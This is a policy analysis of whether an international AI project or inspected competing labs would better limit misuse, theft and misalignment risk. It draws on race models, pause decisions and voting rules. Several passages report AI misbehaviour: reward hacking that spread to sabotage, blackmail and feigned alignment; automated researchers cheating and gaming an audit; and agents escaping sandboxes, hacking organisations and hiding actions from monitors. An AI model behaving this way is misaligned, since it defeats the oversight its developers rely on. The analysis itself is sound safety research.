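This also complicates the effect on governments' fear of each other. Under inspection, a government knows that its rival could withdraw at any time and that inspectors can confirm only that the rival has complied so far, but it can fall back on its own developer. Ownership removes both the rival's head start and that fallback, so a government will feel safer only if it trusts the international project and the search for hidden chips more than it trusts its own companies. Members might also compete over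 whose wishes the system follows, which one commenter calls "a race for alignment to particular subgroups". This would not necessarily speed up training, but it could make each member suspicious of the others' staff.

### Misuse by governments

If the controls hold, ownership protects members well from one another, because a government that needs the others' consent to run the system cannot use it to attack them. Under inspection, a government can order a company on its territory to help with an attack, and a limit on a model's capabilities would not stop this. Preventing it would require rules about use, and inspectors with access to military and intelligence work that states have rarely been willing to show anyone. Under inspection, however, the potential victims would at least have their own systems.

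Ownership does less to protect everyone else. The members could jointly use the system against a country that stayed out. A member government could also use the project's ordinary services to watch its own citizens. The project could refuse, but governments would have to vote to deny service to one another's police. MacAskill's draft treaty defines a safe model partly as one that cannot help "rogue actors" carry out catastrophic plans, and that phrase may not cover a member state.

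### Theft, and misuse by non-state groups

A terrorist group is unlikely to train a frontier system. It would have to steal one, use one as a customer, or download one that somebody had released.

A single project would leave fewer places to steal model weights from, and governments could give it their best protection. But thieves would want its weights more, and it might also offer them more openings if it grew very large. In one example, three companies with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000, any of whom an adversary might bribe or deceive.

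A critic there offers a calculation with numbers the critic admits are made up. Suppose a thief has a 50 per cent chance of breaking into the single project. With three separate projects, the thief has to divide the effort, so the chance of breaking into each falls to 33 per cent. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. To match the single project, each of the three would have to limit the thief's chance to about 21 per cent.

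The calculation assumes that every developer's weights are equally useful to a thief, which is roughly true if the developers are equally advanced. A reply in the paper's defense is that several projects need only be secure enough, whether or not a single project would be more secure. The reply includes a prediction that the US government could give two to five projects protection designed for attacks by capable states. Inspectors could help by holding every developer to the same security standard, so that thieves could not target a careless developer, although Hadshar and Davidson note that such standards might be hard to audit.

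They think a merger is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has more skill and would have a stronger motive. This favours ownership as a defence against terrorists. MacAskill expects security to be harder with more countries involved, so an international project might lose some of that advantage. But states that share in the project have less reason to break into it, and their spies are among the few who could do so.

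Nobody needs to steal a model's weights if its developer releases them openly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that if open models followed the best commercial ones by about four months, Americans might object that every terrorist and rogue nation would have the technology. A single project could keep its weights closed, and without competitors to keep up with, it could be more selective about its customers. Inspected companies would need a rule against open release, and Plan A includes one.

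Either arrangement would leave open what to do about weaker systems. Better algorithms could make a model below MAGIC's compute threshold capable enough to help with a biological attack. Until MAGIC lowered the threshold, somebody would have to inspect the companies building such models, regardless of who owned frontier AI.

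## How much misalignment risk remains without a race?

If every capable state joined an international project and none of them cheated, its staff could take as long as they liked over safety. That would remove the risk that comes from haste. For instance, a company that catches its system rewriting the tests, as in the earlier example, may release it anyway because a rival is about to release something better. The rest of the risk would remain, because it comes from ignorance. Even without a rival, the company might retrain the system until the tampering stops and still be unable to tell whether the system has lost the unwanted aim or only learned to hide it.

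### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the best-known mathematical account of haste. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Only the winner's s then affects the outcome: the AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

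A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team has also made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε whenever it would have won anyway, or ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

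s = μ/(en), which gives a probability of disaster of 1 − μ/(en).

If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses total safety.

When two teams compete with enmity e = 1 and μ = 1, where μ measures how much ability matters relative to cutting corners, both choose a safety level of s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose total safety. Risk also falls as μ rises, because cutting corners helps a team little when ability decides the winner. Risk usually grows with the number of teams.

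If the two hostile teams each learn their own capability, the probability of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, and it is also two thirds if everybody's capability is public. Inspection is meant to stop developers from choosing any level of safety they like. If they could still do so, this result would count against inspection, because inspection exposes what each developer can do.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and form joint projects, which seems to favour international ownership. Their formulas assume a rival, so they do not cover a lone developer, but the answer follows from the model's set-up. Without a rival, a team's expected payoff equals its safety level, s. Safety has no downside for the team, so it chooses s = 1 and the risk falls to zero.

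The result depends entirely on what s = 1, or total safety, means. In the model, a team can always achieve total safety by accepting a lower score, whether or not anyone understands alignment. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the probability of disaster rises as a team skimps on precautions, and they leave the design of those precautions to other researchers. They do not claim to have shown that total safety is always available. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the same assumption in a model of two competing countries, where a winner that raced avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85 and one that observed a moratorium avoids it with certainty.

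### Risk that effort cannot remove

A small change to the model separates haste from ignorance. The change is not in the 2013 paper, and its numbers are purely illustrative. Let s be the safety effort that a developer makes, and let r be the risk that remains after a complete effort because nobody knows how to remove it. The developer succeeds with probability s(1 − r), so

risk = 1 − s(1 − r).

Suppose that racing holds effort down to 0.6 and that ending the race raises it to 1.

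| r | Risk with racing (s = 0.6) | Risk without racing (s = 1) | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21% |

If researchers already know nearly everything they need, racing causes almost all of the danger. If r is 0.6, ending the race is still worthwhile, but even a project that did everything right would more likely than not end in disaster.

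The less anyone knows about alignment, the higher r is, and the less it matters whether inspection or a single project secures more effort. Suppose inspectors could hold companies to an effort of 0.9, while a single project would make a full effort. At r = 0.2, the risk would be 0.28 under inspection and 0.20 under the single project. At r = 0.6, the risks would be 0.64 and 0.60, so the gap would halve from 0.08 to 0.04.

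The formula treats r as fixed, but researchers could use the extra years to learn, which would lower r. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this learning with three competing companies. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, and a year of it at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. The dangerous period runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much compute each company may use to make systems more capable, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1 per cent.

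More safety research without more time reduces the risk far less in this model. If every company had to give a quarter of its compute to safety research but could keep racing, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 per cent.

Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judges that a regime of safety cases would cut it to about 40 per cent. Gan calculates the speed of learning from that reduction, and his results depend heavily on it. If people learned nothing from safety research, delay would make matters worse, because they would spend longer living with systems that stayed just as dangerous.

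*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also models safety as improving with time. In its game between two firms, the level of capability that is safe rises at a constant rate whatever the firms do. There is no risk as long as neither firm exceeds that level, but once either does, both are exposed to disaster. The paper finds that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, which suggests that the earlier warning about information does not hold for every kind of race. Both models help explain when companies would slow down, but they assume that slowing down produces alignment, so they are not evidence that it does.

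### Misalignment from reward hacking

Evidence about r has to come from attempts to align real systems. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues on reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing the intended task. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a language model on real coding tasks whose scoring it could cheat. The model had first learned about the possible cheats from synthetic documents, according to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Once the model began cheating on the coding tasks, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to be better aligned than it was.

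Three remedies worked in the Anthropic study: closing the loopholes, adding more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions describe cheating as acceptable. An inoculated model still cheats, but the cheating does not lead to wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, using the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. They repeated the training five times for each version of the experiment, and by the end the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then tested the models on ten measures of misbehaviour. One gave the model an opportunity to blackmail somebody to stop a new monitoring system, and another let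 it frame a colleague for breaking securities law. The cheating models' average scores across all ten measures were between 0.25 and 0.36, where a higher score is worse. Those trained with inoculating instructions scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, in case developers could not control its later training. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning, so the treatment had succeeded by the usual behavioural tests. But after the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the untreated models, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

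Other results are milder. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models on more varied coding tasks without telling them about any cheats. Both learned to cheat, and one often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, but neither showed much wider misalignment. They also summarise a reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found wider misalignment only in some models and some runs. They are unsure why the results differ, and acknowledge that nearly all their tasks involved software engineering and that their training may have been too weak.

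This is partly encouraging for a patient developer. Closing the loopholes in a large collection of tasks takes time that a racing company might not spend. Inoculating instructions are easy to add once somebody has thought of them. But a careful team that had never heard of the effect would have had little reason to look for it, and researchers still disagree about when it occurs.

The failed inoculation is more worrying. A project that judged the treatment by the model's answers would have approved it, even after another year of the same tests. Jose and Stastny found the fault by running the later training and checking the result, which would be dangerous with a system that might escape.

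### Ten failures and an automated researcher

Developers can also increase safety effort by having AI systems do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five copies of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the scores and tried again.

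For all ten failures, the top-scoring method did better than no treatment on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

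In another trial, closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable system. The retrained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet had been working to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the 65 per cent may overstate how well the retraining worked.

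The agents reduced the failures without eliminating them. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, they closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. They also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught these cases but note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

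The experiment suggests that more effort, which may take days, reduces a failure that researchers can measure. This is good news about alignment but a weak argument for ownership, because each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, which a company in a race can easily afford. A developer without competitors has an advantage mainly where a precaution works but is expensive, or where the research takes years whatever the budget.

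Some research will probably take years. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a system works for days at a time, because researchers can't run hundreds of quick trials on them. Other failures have no benchmark because nobody has encountered them yet. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and later reinforcement learning exposed the failed inoculation in Jose and Stastny's experiment.

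Neither experiment involved a system more capable than people in general. In both, researchers knew what bad behaviour looked like and could safely provoke it.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but false assurances of safety even if the agents doing it had no wish to deceive anyone. Developers cannot give a powerful system a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it takes it, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker systems, and judge how much it reveals. Several pieces of evidence may share a hidden mistake, which would make them look stronger together than they are. Human approval is a poor guide because agents trained to win it will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

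These errors can occur without a race. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Being wrong for decades did little harm, but an overconfident safety assessment might lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

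### Would more time be enough?

Many people who work on AI safety think they mainly need more time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability and moves people and computing away from safety. A race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the technology company Hugging Face, Dario Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He added that developers "must make wise use of the time", according to Common Dreams, an American news and opinion site.

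The time available for safety work depends on politics. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, imagines about ten years under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company can use only its own lead. If alignment takes five years of research, only international cooperation would allow enough time, which states could provide just by agreeing to limit companies.

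The opposing view is that present methods will not suffice however slowly developers apply them. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction, and this claim does not depend on how fast developers work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long studied alignment, take a similar position in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They mention a joint global project as a possible way to avoid racing, but think the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence until the alignment problem is solved, because nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align such a system.

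One of their reasons is that engineers do not write a system's aims into it, and nobody can read those aims from the model weights or set them by hand. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at easier tasks, such as stopping users from tricking chatbots into giving forbidden answers, and that the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. They also doubt that automated research would solve alignment quickly, because early systems might be unable to do it and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use.

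Scher and colleagues also want more time. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they are prepared for one lasting decades. But they oppose using that time to build steadily stronger systems. The disagreement is about whether lessons from one generation of AI apply to the next. If they do, a cautious developer can advance in small steps and correct its mistakes. If they stop applying at some level of capability, small steps only delay the same failure.

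The experiments give some support to each side. The automated researchers' success is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment research makes no progress, and their methods carried over to somewhat larger models. The failed inoculation shows that a treatment can pass every behavioural test it is given and still have the wrong effect. The experiments don't give a value for r, but treating it as close to zero would be rash, because the known remedies are partial and the replications disagree. A project that did so might cause a disaster even with no competitors to rush it.

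Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the halt's restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems of this kind, there was a consensus that the methods worked, and a globally monitored project existed to proceed with caution. In their view, the project would add to that knowledge but could not replace it.

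## Could a single project stop more readily than many labs?

Extra time helps only if developers stop when a system looks dangerous. Supporters of a single project expect it to stop more readily than competing companies would, because no rival would gain from its pause and one decision would halt frontier development everywhere. A company that pauses alone may fall behind without preventing anything, since a competitor can build the same dangerous system a few months later.

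Competition can keep even a well-meaning company going. RogerDearnaley gives an example in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose a lab thinks that hurrying ahead has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if it does so itself, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. The lab may find a 20 per cent risk of disaster horrifying, but if it expects its rivals to hurry ahead regardless, it will think that stopping alone would double the risk. A single project would only have to compare the risk of going on with the risk of waiting.

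### One decision or five

Labs can also fail to stop because one of them misjudges the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take a step that affects all the others. If each member relies on its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best, even when everyone wants only the common good, because the member who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to act.

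Suppose five labs receive a warning about a kind of system that really is dangerous, and each lab has a 0.8 probability of heeding it. If they judge independently, the chance that all five stop is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. About two times out of three, at least one lab carries on, and one may be enough for a catastrophe. A single project whose managers were no wiser than those of any one lab would stop with probability 0.8.

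The improvement comes from having one binding decision, which states could also have under inspection if they agreed that every developer must stop when a regulator orders a halt. A regulator that judged as well as one lab would also stop everybody with a probability of 0.8. If it halted development whenever at least three of five independent assessors, each as good as a lab, called for it, the probability would rise to 0.94. A single project could set up the same kind of panel, although its assessors might all depend on the project for their jobs.

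Under inspection, the regulator relies on the governments that host the labs to enforce its order, and these figures leave out the chance that one refuses. If the United States and China each enforced the order with probability 0.9, the panel's 0.94 would fall to about 0.76, slightly worse than the single project. A project on neutral ground could switch off its own machines without needing either government to enforce the order.

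The figures also depend on independent judgement. Labs that rely on the same evaluation tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, the probability that all five labs stop is the same as the probability that any one of them does, and the panel's judgement is no more reliable than a single member's.

The unilateralist's curse has critics. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that members of a group defer to one another, but *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that they concede history does not support this advice. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to treat the curse as a flaw in any group of agents. If a lab that knew it might be mistaken saw four competitors stop, it could take that as evidence that it had missed something. But it would have to be able to see them stop, and it might welcome the chance to overtake them.

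### How competing labs stopped in 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence of how companies behave under this pressure. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In June it pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. A critic in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says the company will never have to keep that pledge.

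Anthropic acted more cautiously than it had pledged to. The same critic cites a post by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

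On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations, as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A month later, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. The essay links to an employees' letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

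He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the pace of progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the American government would have to exempt competitors from antitrust law so that they could talk to each other. The third step was negotiation with authoritarian governments. A single project would not need an antitrust exemption, and neither would companies obeying a government order to stop.

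Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, as Financial Express reported in *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Eight days later OpenAI had to stop again, this time pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI blocked the models' access to the internet and had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, OpenAI fixed the faults, and reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

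Anthropic, a rival, released Claude Opus 5.5 on the third day of the pause, though it had no doubt planned the release well before.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had reported weaknesses from an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

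In late September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. The company had planned to release it publicly in October, but the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Anthropic took its largest step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic did this to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, not in response to an incident, and moved technical staff to that work. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause came three weeks after Anthropic released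 new versions of two of its advanced models.

Anthropic added a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on more capable ones, although safety work may continue. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors, who want new models quickly.

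NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied within hours with its own essay, but said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards. Outsiders cannot easily verify Anthropic's delay either. The critic in Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pre-training start. He still believes that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

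These companies stopped despite competition, which counts against the simplest version of the case for monopoly. But the stops were short, and OpenAI's followed obvious failures. Eleven days was long enough to repair a sandbox, but not to learn why a model had tried to leave it. The company also already had a reason to make the repair, since the sandbox had let its models attack other businesses.

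The longer waits under discussion are also modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delays were this short because research continued during the wait with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Both are far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

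Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be too little to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that doing so would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research at once and use the time to negotiate one. No company has tried to stop for that long, and it is hard to see how one could survive it while its competitors kept working.

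### What might keep a monopoly going

A single project could survive a long halt, but starting one might be hard because the project's members would already have spent enormous sums. Forethought's William MacAskill, whose plan for an international project is modelled on Intelsat, expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. A minister who had defended that expense would be reluctant to explain why the resulting model was not being used. Companies also have sunk costs and impatient investors, but they can recover some of the money by selling older models, while a government's reputation may depend on the new model it promised.

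The staff would also have a mandate to build advanced AI. MacAskill's draft treaty aims to build AGI that is safe, secure and beneficial, and he plans for the project eventually to build superintelligence. Officials who stopped for several years would be failing at the job their governments had created the project to do. Earlier state projects have faced similar schedule pressure.

A long halt would also disappoint other countries. Members would be due a share of the profits in proportion to their investment, and the project would have promised equity and cheap access to countries outside it. All of them would get much less than they had expected in return for giving up their own developers. Some might then ask for the project to resume, or decide that the bargain had failed and start training again.

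A single project would also lose the pressure of being compared with other labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic tries to create a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but OpenAI did promise to admit evaluators on the same day that Anthropic made that promise. If a single project ignored a warning, nobody could point to another lab that had stopped because of it.

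These pressures seem weaker than the fear of being overtaken, at least when a pause would last years. A company that stopped for two years might not survive, while an international project paused for that long would be expensive and unpopular but could start again where it left off. The difference is less clear for a pause of a few weeks, because a company can survive one and may need it to keep its customers' trust.

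### Who could stop the Intelsat-style project?

MacAskill's plan is detailed enough to show who could order a halt. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. The plan reserves 10 per cent of the equity for countries that agree not to train frontier models. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no vote.

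Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The appendix to Forethought's plan, which contains the draft treaty, lists nine kinds of major decision, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, which company should build it and what limits to place on the values it is trained to have. Neither starting nor halting a training run is on the list. The list may be incomplete, since MacAskill introduces it with the word "include", but as the draft stands, a halt would be an ordinary decision. The United States could stop a run that everyone else wanted to continue, which is helpful if the Americans are the cautious ones, but it could also continue a run that every other member wanted to stop, because the others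 together have at most 48 per cent of the vote.

The smaller founders would have more power over deployment. If four of them refused, only five of the nine would be left and the project could not deploy the model. But this protection appears only in the plan's main text. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes and does not mention the founders' separate agreement.

That omission could let the United States take major decisions alone. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the count excluded non-voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, which is just enough. MacAskill may not intend the votes to work like this, but the draft does not rule it out.

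One promising provision in the draft would require development to follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties further progress to safety measures. Two-thirds of the votes would have to approve the policy. It could require a halt whenever a model failed a certain evaluation, so nobody would need to win a vote in the middle of a crisis. But the draft leaves the policy's contents open. It also makes enforcing the project's agreements a major decision. If that includes enforcing the policy, the other members could not enforce it against the United States, because they could not reach the required two-thirds without American votes.

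The founders' kill switches might be a more effective way to stop the project, though they too appear only in the main text. MacAskill intends them to prevent the United States from seizing the data centres after the project has built AGI. He does not specify whether one leader could act alone or who could turn the machines back on. If one leader could act alone, New Zealand could stop a training run even if everyone else objected.

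A founding country that could switch off the project's data centres probably wouldn't do so over an ambiguous test result. Switching off another country's data centres would be a serious diplomatic act, and the leader who ordered it would have to justify it with evidence that the project's own experts might dispute. MacAskill himself doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own, which would leave the American chips running.

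### Continue unless stopped, or stop unless approved

In MacAskill's plan, deploying a model requires the members' approval, but training continues unless they stop it. The choice of default greatly affects the chance of a halt. Suppose again that five independent assessors each judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether the system is dangerous or safe, and that a decision needs a two-thirds majority, or four votes.

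| Rule | Chance of halting a dangerous system | Chance of halting a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues unless four vote to stop it | 74% | under 1% |
| Training stops unless four vote to approve it | 99% | 26% |

The people and their judgement are the same in both rows. Two assessors missing the danger is enough for the run to continue under the first rule, while at least four must miss it under the second.

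The stricter rule would also delay about a quarter of the safe systems. A company in a race would resist that, since a false alarm might let its competitors overtake it. A single project would lose time and money but would have no competitors to overtake it, which is perhaps the best reason to expect a monopoly to stop more readily.

A collective limit can make the stricter rule practical for companies too. Under Plan A, no developer may pass the capability ceiling until both governments raise it, so a false alarm delays every developer. Approving each company's models separately would work less well, because one company could lose months to a mistaken objection while its competitors went ahead.

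The rule also has to apply early enough. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the model that reached the internet in September did so in a research environment. If either incident happened in MacAskill's project, it would come before the members' vote on deployment, which is their strongest formal power.

The heads of both companies have proposed versions of "stop unless approved" for the whole industry. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants legislation "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI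 propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference is that the decision would rest with the law in Amodei's proposal and with an agreement between labs in OpenAI's. The OpenAI essay does not specify who would check that a lab had respected a threshold, or what would happen if it had not.

Under either proposal, somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. If nobody knows how to do that, an honest assessor can never approve anything, and the rule becomes an indefinite ban. Companies would press for easier tests, and so would the member states of a single project that had already paid for the next model.

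## Can inspectors enforce alignment standards that do not yet exist?

Inspectors cannot yet enforce an alignment standard because nobody has written one that works. They could still check many other things about a developer, and some of those checks would reduce the danger without settling whether a system is aligned.

Rules for developers can cover inputs, processes or outcomes. Input rules limit what goes into a system, such as the number of chips or the compute used in a training run. Process rules set out what the developer must do, such as run certain tests, contain the model, report incidents and give somebody the authority to order a halt. Outcome rules require the finished system to be aligned. A developer could obey every input and process rule and still build a misaligned system.

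### Counting chips

Input rules are the easiest to check because the supply of chips is concentrated. According to a United Nations brief (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Under Plan A, auditors in the factories would confirm that new chips went only to licensed buyers. They would trace older chips through sales records, and most older chips are in large data centres that would be hard to hide. A group might try to avoid these checks by linking ordinary computers together, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

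Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing, preferably without learning a company's secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how two parties that distrust each other might do this. Taps on the data centre's network record what passes between the machines. The operator commits to these records in advance, so it cannot change them later without being noticed. Inspectors then pick a few at random and examine them in a sealed environment, where separate hardware can rerun the same computation. If the results differ, the operator has to explain why. Because inspectors check only a sample, nobody has to repeat all of the work.

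*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative inventions, and some with existing hardware. But the verification equipment is not ready to install. *Introducing Plan A* allows one or two years to prepare it, and the Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* calls for prototypes, test sites and a first fully verifiable data centre.

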